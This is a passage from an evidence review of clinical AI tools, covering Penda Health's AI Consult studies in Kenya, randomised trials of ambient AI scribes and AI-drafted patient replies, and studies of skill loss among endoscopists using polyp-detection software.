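Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. The analysis covered 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it, who saw 39,579 patients between them. The paper's headline figure of 39,849 apparently comes from swapping two digits in the size of one group. The model also ran silently for the clinicians without the tool, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received.

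A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table gives the results from March onwards, after a one-month introductory period. The last two columns are calculated from the published reductions.

| Type of error | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) | Visits with an error, no tool | Visits with an error, with tool |
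|---|---|---|---|
| History | 32% (22% to 41%) | 28% | 19% |
| Investigations | 10% (1% to 19%) | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7% to 24%) | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% (7% to 18%) | 57% | 50% |

The physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29. Random disagreement usually hides a real difference and is unlikely to create a false one, so this doesn't undermine the result much. A bigger limitation is that the physicians saw only the patients' records.

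Patients reported little difference. When Penda phoned them eight days later, 3.8% of those treated with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those treated without it. That difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered. Patients' behaviour may also be a poor guide to quality. Patients given medicines the raters judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those given only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicines they wanted.

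OpenAI had a direct interest in the outcome. Seven of the paper's 18 authors worked there, and the company supplied the model, funded the study, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis. Another ten authors worked at Penda. Random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much those interests could affect the result, but an independent test was still needed.

### Getting clinicians to respond

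Penda tracked the share of visits in which the last check in at least one category was still red, which it called the "left in red" rate. At first the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so showing clinicians the alerts made almost no difference.

Clinicians often didn't act on red alerts, for more than one reason. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) explains that they often ignored the alerts because they didn't know how important the alerts were. Korom and colleagues report that early in the rollout red alerts were not reliably visible, and that the system slowed down badly when many clinicians used it at once. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicines, so a warning about the prescription came too late.

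Penda made the software faster and revised its instructions to the model. From March it also coached clinicians individually, appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool, and told them how their left-in-red rate compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. The best tenth of clinicians reached zero, while the worst tenth's rate rose again towards the end.

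The reduction in treatment errors was 4% during the first month and 13% afterwards. Korom and colleagues attribute the improvement to the coaching, which is plausible, but the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap, and the reduction in investigation errors was slightly smaller after the first month. The repairs and the coaching also came close together, and no group got one without the other, so a hospital that copied only the coaching might see a smaller benefit.

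Coaching clinicians to clear red alerts makes sense if the alerts are usually right. The physicians who rated the visits found treatment errors in 68% of those left in red, 54% of those left in yellow and 34% of those left in green, which suggests that the colours indicate the risk of a treatment error. The rate of errors in investigations did not differ by colour. A green tick could also reassure a clinician who should look again, since about a third of visits left in green had treatment errors.

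The left-in-red rate also counts a justified refusal as a failure, so a clinician can fall in the rankings for a correct decision. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything.

### Better care or better notes

Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer red alerts. The share of their visits in which the first check in at least one category was red fell from 45% to 35% over the study, while the share for clinicians without the tool stayed between 45% and 50%. OpenAI and Korom et al. take this as evidence that clinicians learned to avoid mistakes.

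Clinicians may instead have learned what to write. AI Consult can't see the patient, so it can't tell whether a clinician never examined a child's ears or examined them and didn't record it. The largest improvement was in history-taking, where raters depend most on how much the clinician wrote down. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters by the end compared with 490 in the other group. But notes in both groups had grown by about the same amount since the start, and red alerts fell only in the group with the tool, so length alone can't explain the fall. Clinicians could still have learned to include the details that the model checks for.

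Treatment is a better test of learning, because a prescription is an order that the pharmacy fills and is harder to improve by rewording. The share of first treatment checks that came back red fell by 10 to 15 percentage points over time, and the physician raters found fewer wrong medicines. But an alert about the history earlier in the same visit could have led the clinician to a better prescription without any lasting learning. Korom and colleagues reply that first checks on the history also improved, which no earlier alert can explain. However, the history is also where clinicians can most easily word their notes to satisfy the tool, so neither measure alone establishes lasting learning.

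The researchers also had two OpenAI models rate the records. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be due to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Notes that pass one language model's check may well get better ratings from another. But a more consistent rater would also find a larger effect, so the gap alone doesn't show that Goodhart's law is the cause.

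Clinicians probably did some of both. Penda could test for learning by hiding the alerts from experienced users for a month while the model kept running silently. If they had learned, their rate of red first checks would stay low, at least for treatment. Finding out whether patients get better care requires someone other than the clinician to assess the patients. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used this approach at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria, with on-site physicians and laboratory tests.

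### The randomised trial

Four days after the rollout study ended, a more thorough test of patients' outcomes began at Penda, with fewer patients but almost complete follow-up. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested the same tool, still running on GPT-4o, in all 16 clinics. The paper was published on 26 June 2026, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no part in the trial's design or analysis.

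The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and analysed 9,347 of their patients. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the cases without knowing which group the clinician was in.

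Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, which is unusual but not suspicious, because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of patients in the AI group and 9% in the control group. The researchers estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients and one more.

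The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, which was a large effect to expect from a tool that comments on notes. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover within two weeks regardless of what the clinician writes, so a modest improvement in care would be hard to detect.

As in the rollout study, the records improved. Among 2,000 visits that experts reviewed, the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the notes and the treatment plan were each about 70% higher with the tool. NIHR Birmingham BRC's headline describes this as an improvement in clinicians' decisions. But correct antibiotic use in feverish patients did not improve (42% with the tool and 46% without), nor did the diagnosis or treatment of high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so they don't rule out an improvement in the care patients received. Spending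 on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents.

Some of the control clinicians had probably used AI Consult before, since the earlier version was available across Penda's clinics in 2024. If they had learned from it, the trial would understate the tool's benefit.

The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They considered 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 28% of cases, so they must have objected to at least half of the cases where clinicians followed the advice partly. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so its results may be closer than the rollout study's to what a clinic would get by just switching it on.

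### Who made the decision and who watched the tool

In both studies the clinician made the final decision, and the trial's protocol left treating clinicians fully responsible for managing their patients. Penda had much more control over its tool than the hospitals had over the sepsis model. OpenAI supplied a general-purpose model and Penda's record vendor built the software around it, but Penda wrote the instructions and set the thresholds, which makes it a developer as well as the deployer. Its managers could also see what the model received and returned in more than 8,000 checks a day. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that the tool was outside its remit.

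During the rollout, Penda's quality team reviewed all 12 safety concerns that staff reported and found none in which the tool's advice had caused harm. This is weak evidence of safety, because someone has to notice a problem before reporting it. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when clinicians still had to request advice. They found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final record. An internal Penda audit of 100 cases from the same version had found no unsafe advice. If the true rate were 7.8%, fewer than one in a thousand such audits would find none by chance, so the reviewers probably used different standards for what counts as harmful.

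The trial had stronger oversight, with an independent safety board that reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial. None of the 33 hospitalisations and deaths appeared to be related to the tool, although the trial was far too small to rule out rare harms.

Making clinicians acknowledge red alerts also creates a record that they were warned. That record can protect patients, but it can also be used to blame the clinician. Early in the rollout, when there was no such record, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which the model had produced several red alerts. The alerts recommended giving oxygen and rechecking the child's breathing, but Penda's reviewers could not establish whether the clinician saw them.

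## AI-written notes and messages

Unlike the software at Penda Health, which commented on notes that clinicians had written, an ambient scribe writes the note itself and the clinician checks it. Many US hospitals also have software that drafts replies to patients' messages. Vendors sell both as ways to save clinicians effort, but whether they do depends largely on how hard it is for clinicians to proofread text they didn't write.

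### How the software drafts a note or a reply

The doctor switches on the scribe, often on a phone, at the start of the visit. Speech-recognition software turns the recording into a transcript and tries to identify the speakers. A language model then turns the transcript into a note with the usual parts, such as the patient's history and the plan. The doctor edits the draft and signs it. Abridge, one of the main vendors, supports more than 100 million conversations a year, according to PYMNTS's *As AI Listens In on Doctor Visits, States Are Writing the Rules*.

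*Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* contrasts AI scribes with dictation, in which the doctor speaks the words she wants written. A scribe has to pick out what matters from a conversation, so it can leave out details, attribute a statement to the wrong person or make something up. Suppose a woman with high blood pressure mentions that she stopped taking her tablets last week because they made her dizzy, and her daughter mentions having asthma. The draft note could leave out that the woman stopped her tablets, or record the asthma as hers. A scribe that works only from sound also can't record an examination finding that nobody says aloud.

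When a patient sends a message through the hospital's online portal, the record system passes it to a language model along with some of the patient's data. The model drafts a reply, which the clinician can edit, send as it is or replace with her own. The model may have much less information about the patient than she does. In the system that *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* examined, it had access to medications but not to the notes from earlier visits.

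To check a scribe's note, the doctor has to compare it with her memory of the visit. To check a drafted reply, she has to read the patient's message and perhaps the chart, which is most of the work of answering it.

### Two randomised trials of scribes

Hospitals bought AI scribes before anyone had published a randomised trial of their effect on clinicians. The first two trials appeared in *NEJM AI* at the end of 2025.

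*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a two-month trial in which researchers at UCLA randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians from 14 specialties to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use a rival product called Nabla, or write notes as usual. The main outcome was the time spent on each note. The physicians also filled in a four-item task-load questionnaire derived from the NASA-TLX.

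*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a 24-week trial of Abridge, an AI scribe, at the University of Wisconsin's health system. The 66 participants were 48 physicians and 18 nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They were randomly assigned to start using the scribe in week 1, 7 or 13, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. The main outcomes were burnout and professional fulfilment.

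The table compares working with the scribe to working without it, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The Wisconsin figures come from Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* and are converted from hours to minutes.

| Scribe | Logged time on notes | Reported load or burnout |
|---|---|---|
| Nabla (UCLA) | 9.5% less per note (1.8% to 17.2% less) | Task load 32 points lower out of 400 (64 lower to 0.4 higher) |
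| DAX Copilot (UCLA) | 1.7% less per note (9.4% less to 5.9% more) | Task load 40 points lower out of 400 (8 to 72 lower) |
| Abridge (Wisconsin) | 22 minutes less per day (10 to 33 less) | Burnout 0.44 points lower on a five-point scale (0.25 to 0.62 lower) |

The time savings are modest. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that users of Nabla, an AI scribe, spent 41 seconds less on the average note than before the trial, but physicians without a scribe also got 18 seconds faster. That leaves a saving of 23 seconds per note, or about 8 minutes over a day with 20 visits. This average covers all visits, but physicians with access to Nabla used it in only 30% of them. If the whole saving came from those visits, it was more than a minute for each. Using the scribe every time might not save that much per visit, because physicians probably chose the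 visits where they expected it to help.

*Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (Rethinking Clinical Trials, 2026) also reports that clinicians in Wisconsin did 30 minutes less work per day outside working hours. But when Afshar and Baumann removed the most extreme 3% of observations, the reduction shrank to about 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant. The saving in time spent on notes held up in a similar check. Professional fulfilment rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant.

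In a post that OncoDaily republished, Karandeep Singh put the time saved in the two trials at 7 to 22 minutes a day. Singh, who led much of the Michigan research on Epic's sepsis model and now works at UC San Diego Health, warned that some of these figures may be too high because they rely on the record software's own usage data.

### Measured time and reported load

DAX users at UCLA did not clearly save time, but their task load fell at least as much as that of Nabla users, who did save some. The difference between the two products may be due to chance, but time savings are still unlikely to be the main reason DAX users felt less burdened.

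A much larger study by Rotenstein and colleagues (*JAMA*, April 2026) raises the same doubt. HealthDay's *AI scribe use modestly reduces clinical documentation time* (2026) reports that 21% of the 8,581 clinicians studied, at five US academic institutions, adopted a scribe. Adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours than the others, but only 13.4 fewer minutes in the record as a whole, so some of the saved time may have gone to other tasks in the record. In Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*, senior author Rebecca Mishuris said savings this small are unlikely to fully explain the drop in burnout that earlier studies found.

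Clinicians also overestimate the savings. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a pilot study at one medical group, usage data showed 13.6 fewer minutes of note-writing a day, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. Most participants reported saving hours each week in time outside clinic alone. The usage figure covered only frequent users, who presumably saved the most, so the gap may be wider across all participants. The study found no significant change in burnout.

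Writing a note may be more tiring than correcting one, minute for minute, and a doctor who isn't typing can look at the patient. Those would be benefits that a time log doesn't record. But the participants knew they had the scribe, and in many studies they had volunteered to try it. Some of the relief may also come from checking the notes less carefully. A trial could test this by planting errors in some drafts and counting how many the doctors corrected.

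The most dramatic results come from weaker studies:

- **Kansas.** In *Impact of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Cognitive Load*, 40 clinicians worked one clinic session with Abridge and one without, in random order. Their NASA-TLX scores were roughly half as high with it, but one session shows little about how they would feel after a year.
- **Emergency departments.** *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* reports a fall from 72 to 32 on the NASA-TLX. Only 25 of 329 clinicians answered the first survey and 15 the second, they were mostly different people, and all 15 were active users.
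- **Six health systems.** *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* found that burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% of participants within 30 days, with no comparison group.
- **Mass General Brigham and Emory.** Becker's Hospital Review's *AI reduces clinician burnout at Mass General Brigham, Emory* gives survey response rates of between 11% and 30%, and notes that Mass General Brigham has invested in Abridge.

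Clinicians who gave up on a scribe are probably less likely to answer a survey about it. One who did answer the survey in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* called the scribe "far less time-saving than I had anticipated".

*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of several kinds of AI tool. Pooling the three that used the same work-exhaustion questionnaire (the two randomised trials and a study of drafted messages) showed a drop in exhaustion of 0.35 points (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.58). The estimated effect in a new setting ranges from a drop of 1.03 to a rise of 0.33, so a hospital that buys such a tool can't be confident that its staff will feel less exhausted.

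Other kinds of AI had mixed effects on workload. A sepsis alert in a paediatric emergency department raised NASA-TLX workload scores from 43 to 57. With software that marks possible prostate cancers on scans, radiologists reported about the same workload, but their reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes per case. In a simulation of emergency blood transfusion, the average NASA-TLX score was 57.1 with a computerised guide and 64.5 with a paper one. A plausible reason is that the transfusion guide replaced something clinicians already had to do, while the sepsis alert and the marks on scans gave them something extra to check. But Gong and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence on imaging and decision support as very low, and none of the 21 studies measured the burden of verification with a validated instrument.

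### How accurate the notes are

Neither trial gives a reliable error rate. UCLA's physicians answered a survey, in which they reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally". The most common were omissions and wrong pronouns, and the trial recorded one mild safety incident. A survey of this kind can include only the errors that physicians noticed. (UCLA Health's press release about the trial was itself an AI draft that people had reviewed and edited.)

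In Wisconsin, a language model scored 7,966 notes on a five-point scale. The averages were 4.44 for accuracy, 4.57 for thoroughness and 3.97 for pulling information together. Accuracy varied the most from note to note, so the good average may hide some poor notes. A language model may also overlook another model's mistakes, which could have happened when OpenAI's models rated Penda's records. Professional coders separately compared the diagnoses in 6,110 notes with the billing codes. The diagnoses and codes matched better in notes written with the scribe (6.9 out of 10) than in those written without it (5.9), but a note can match its billing codes and still omit something the patient said.

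### Drafted replies save little time

The first studies of drafted replies in live use, from 2024, also found a lower task load without time savings. At Stanford, 162 clinicians had access to GPT-4 drafts for five weeks. They used about a fifth of the drafts, and their task-load score fell by 23%, but they didn't answer messages measurably faster. At UC San Diego, doctors with drafts spent longer reading and no less time replying.

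Newer findings are mostly similar. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In real clinics, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. Time savings were inconsistent, but many clinicians felt less burdened.

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) suggests one reason for the lack of savings. At a large New York health system, the software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so staff had drafts to look at even when no reply was needed. The 75 health professionals in the study used 19.4% of the drafts. Better instructions to the model raised use from 12% to 20%.

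A Dartmouth study compared AI drafts with what doctors had written in 146,000 conversations with more than 10,000 patients. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* reports that the drafts were often too long, skipped follow-up questions and contained irrelevant or inaccurate details, and concludes that they often create more editing work than they save. The study estimated editing work from how much the drafts differed from doctors' own replies. This measure is imperfect because a doctor might be content to send a draft that she would have worded differently.

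### Eighteen drafts with four errors

Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors proofread such drafts in a simulation that they published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the set-up. Twenty practising primary-care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, edited them as they saw fit and "sent" them. Four of the drafts contained errors:

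- a misspelt drug name
- outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply about stomach viruses to the parent of a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the average doctor missed two-thirds of the errors. Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor corrected all four.

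Between seven and nine of the doctors (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without any edits. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited each faulty draft and still left the error in. An edit therefore doesn't show that a doctor checked the medical content, which matters for hospitals that use the amount of editing as evidence of careful review.

Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts, 80% said the drafts reduced their cognitive workload and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. The same doctors had just missed most of the errors, so a reported drop in workload is poor evidence that doctors are still checking properly. Biro and colleagues suspect that the doctors became complacent because most of the drafts were fine.

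The simulation had no group that wrote replies from scratch, so it can't show how many of the errors the drafts caused. A doctor writing her own reply wouldn't copy someone else's misspelling, but she might still mistake ketoacidosis for a stomach bug. The doctors also knew that no real patient would receive their messages, which may have made them less careful.

### Why omissions are harder to notice

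As with the AI advice in Wu's tests, a doctor can find an omission in a draft only if she knows what it should include. Once she has worked that out, the draft saves her little besides typing.

Biro's results only weakly suggest that doctors miss omissions more often than false statements. Fifteen of the 20 doctors missed the child's ketoacidosis, while the average miss rate implies that about 13 missed each of the other errors, including the misspelt drug name. With so few doctors, a difference of two could easily be due to chance.

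Omissions matter a lot in messages because the right reply is often a question. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* analysed 201 AI replies. Of the 139 that answered general rather than clerical messages, 37% showed shortcomings in gathering information and 30% showed strengths. If a patient writes that her calf is sore and the draft recommends rest, every sentence in the draft may be true, but the doctor still has to notice that it doesn't ask whether the calf is swollen.

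When an AI scribe leaves something out of a note, the doctor will often notice only if she remembers what was said. If she signs her notes at the end of the afternoon, she may have forgotten what the woman with high blood pressure said about her tablets. She could check the recording, but replaying a twenty-minute visit takes far longer than the four minutes or so that UCLA's physicians spent on a note. A vendor could link each sentence of the note to the matching part of the transcript, which would make false statements quicker to check but wouldn't help the doctor find omissions.

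### Who gets the saved time

Doctors benefit less from a scribe if their employer fills the saved time with more patients. So far the increase looks small. In Rotenstein's study, adopters had 0.49 more visits a week than they would otherwise have had. A doctor who works four eight-hour clinic days would save about 54 minutes a week in the record. If a visit lasts 20 minutes, the extra half visit takes up about 10 of those minutes, less than a fifth of the saving.

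That average covers an early period and could rise. In the study of six health systems, clinicians with scribes were more inclined to agree that they could fit in extra patients in an emergency. A manager might take this as a sign of spare capacity. Singh warned that health systems counting on extra visits to pay for the scribes may be disappointed.

After the trial, the University of Wisconsin expanded its AI scribe to 556 clinicians, while the number using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35 and the cost of that service fell by $4.4 million. A doctor who had a human scribe was already proofreading notes written for her, so the new tool may not save her any time. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a programme of human scribes in two emergency departments that cut documentation time by 36%, far more than either product at UCLA. The settings are too different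 for a fair comparison, but hospitals that replace human scribes with software should test the software against the scribes it replaces.

Much less is known about memory. Writing a note makes a doctor decide what mattered, which may help her remember the patient. But Bainbridge's plant operators could write down readings without noticing them, which suggests that writing alone isn't enough. A doctor who listens instead of typing may also remember more, and patients interviewed in Wisconsin found their clinicians more attentive. Neither randomised trial listed recall as an outcome. A simple test would be to ask doctors, a week later and without the record, what they had planned for patients seen with and without the scribe.

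### What the signature accepts

A doctor who signs a note or sends a reply adopts the text as her own, even if another person or an AI wrote it. State rules build on this. PYMNTS reports that Rhode Island requires a review of AI-written notes, and that California requires a disclaimer on AI messages that no clinician has read. The California rule relies heavily on the clinician's reading. Doctors in Biro's simulation read the reply about stomach viruses before sending it, so a similar reply could presumably go out without the disclaimer.

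John Mafi, the UCLA trial's senior author, says that scribes require "active physician oversight, not passive acceptance". This is fair in one respect, because the doctor was in the room and knows more about the visit than a nurse knows about how a sepsis score was calculated. But if a hospital wants her to check every draft carefully, it has to schedule time for it.

The doctor doesn't control the software either. Afshar and Baumann point out that the vendor can change a scribe without notice, so it may not work in week 15 as it did in week 2. After a change, a doctor who has learned which mistakes to look for may be looking for the wrong ones. The Wisconsin team checked usage and documentation data every two weeks for sudden shifts and found none in the scribe's performance. Only the hospital or the vendor can do this, because one doctor's notes are too few to reveal a small change.

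Patients have sued over the recording of their visits. Hughes, in *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use*, describes a proposed class action filed on 8 April 2026. The plaintiffs allege that Sutter Health and MemorialCare, two California health systems, used Abridge to record visits without meaningful consent, in breach of state privacy law and the federal Wiretap Act. California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to a recording. Mondaq's *Ready, Set, Press Pause* reports that more than a dozen states have similar rules. It advises asking for any required consent at every recorded visit and having a plan for relatives in the room. Sharp HealthCare in San Diego faces a similar suit. ICT&health's *Rechtszaak VS over mogelijke privacy schending AI-verslaglegging*, a Dutch report on that case, notes that Abridge's website advises clinicians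 to ask for consent and suggests wording.

Telling patients about the scribe may not be enough. Ferrarin (2026), in *Highmark Health Network Hit With Suit Over AI Recording Use*, reported a proposed class action against Allegheny Health Network in Pennsylvania and its parent company. According to National Law Review's *AI in the Exam Room*, patients allegedly knew about the tool but not that their conversations would go to Abridge, which might keep them for commercial purposes. National Law Review's *The Doctor Is In … and So Is the AI* describes a similar claim in a suit against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio, about a vendor using children's visits to improve its models.

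All four suits are against the health systems that chose the scribe, and none is about a mistake in a note. If an omission harms a patient, her lawyer will probably ask the doctor who signed the note about it first.

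## Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

Most of the experiments so far measured how clinicians perform while using an AI tool. Researchers studying colonoscopy have begun to examine how doctors who are used to a tool perform without it.

During a colonoscopy, a specialist called an endoscopist passes a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel, then inspects the lining while slowly drawing the camera back. She looks for polyps (growths on the lining), especially adenomas, the polyps that can turn into cancer, so she can remove them. Endoscopists miss 20% to 26% of adenomas in routine practice, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection*.

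### How the software marks the video

Polyp-detection software analyses the camera's video in real time. Developers train it on large sets of colonoscopy images and videos in which people have labelled the polyps. When part of the picture looks like a polyp, the software draws a box around it, and some systems also make a sound. The endoscopist decides whether to remove the growth. The software can mark only what the camera shows, so it can't detect a polyp hidden behind a fold that the endoscopist didn't check.

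The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of her colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. If she examines 200 patients and finds adenomas in 50 of them, her rate is 25%, whether those patients had one adenoma each or five. The rate doesn't measure how many adenomas she missed, but patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to get bowel cancer later. The rate also depends on the patients, since older people and men have more adenomas.

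*Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* describes a pooled analysis of 28 randomised trials in which the software raised the detection rate by a relative 20%, mainly because endoscopists found more very small growths. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that the software reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

### Four centres in Poland

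Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software at the end of 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on, so the same 19 endoscopists worked both with and without it. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was 27.6 years.

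The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before the centres introduced the software and in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after that, to give the doctors time to get used to the software.

| Examinations | Number | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
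| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

Automation bias can't directly explain this fall, because on those days the software gave no output to follow. In a letter that shares the study's title, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) contrast automation bias with a slower change they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably does part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and attend to other things. An endoscopist might watch each frame less closely and take more care to expose the whole lining. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that this change is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong.

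Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when the software was on. Doctors who have learned to wait for the software to draw a box on the screen may keep waiting when it is off.

### Objections and replies

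The two groups of patients differed slightly. Those examined after the software arrived were younger (median age 59, compared with 62), which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The researchers could adjust for both. They had less information about why patients had come, which was unknown for 35% of patients before the software arrived and 40% after.

The doctors may also have been busier. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and that tired or hurried doctors find less. According to Budzyń and colleagues, Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Some of the extra examinations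 therefore probably replaced screening examinations that the study didn't count, and the doctors' total workload may have risen by less than the study's count did. But the researchers concede that the change could have affected the result. They had no data on how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which would have shown whether the doctors were hurrying.

Detection with the software on was also lower than before its introduction, although that difference could be due to chance. A loss of skill could explain this if it cancelled out the software's benefit. Another change over those months, such as in the mix of patients, could also explain it, because it would lower detection with or without the software.

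Detection fell in all four centres. The researchers told The Hospitalist that a fall in several centres and among most endoscopists "points to a genuine change in behavior", but the suspension of screening also affected all four centres. The fall was largest in the two centres that started with the highest rates, and the researchers acknowledge in the paper that this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good period to be followed by a more ordinary one.

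Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the short period supports their finding, because experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change in that time for unrelated reasons. But the short period also makes a true loss of skill harder to believe, and a change of habit seems more plausible.

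The doctors still found about 0.06 advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per colonoscopy, so they may have been missing mainly less dangerous growths. In their reply to the letters, the researchers describe their study as a way to generate hypotheses, and Sánchez treats it as an early signal.

If using the software did weaken the doctors' skill, the result also casts doubt on trials of the software itself. A trial that compared only days with and without the software after its introduction would show that the software raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, even though the same doctors had achieved 28.4% before they had it.

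### Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that doesn't require laboratory confirmation. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study, so the two findings don't come from rival research groups.

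| Endoscopists | Before | With software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 past colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after the removal differed significantly from its rate before. Among the experienced doctors, three got better and three got worse.

Pedersen and colleagues think differences in study design explain why their result differs from the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so a temporary effect could have worn off. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it. And the Norwegian measure would not register a fall in the detection of the smallest adenomas. The result for experienced doctors is also fairly imprecise. Its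 confidence interval allows for a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

A Japanese study fits the idea of a temporary effect less well. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises the study, which covered 53 endoscopists and 4,712 colonoscopies over three years. The hospital had the software in half of its examination rooms, so its doctors presumably alternated between working with and without it, as the Polish ones did. Yet in examinations without the software, doctors who had started with a detection rate of 25% or more kept improving, and those who had started lower showed no significant change. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because doctors may improve with experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

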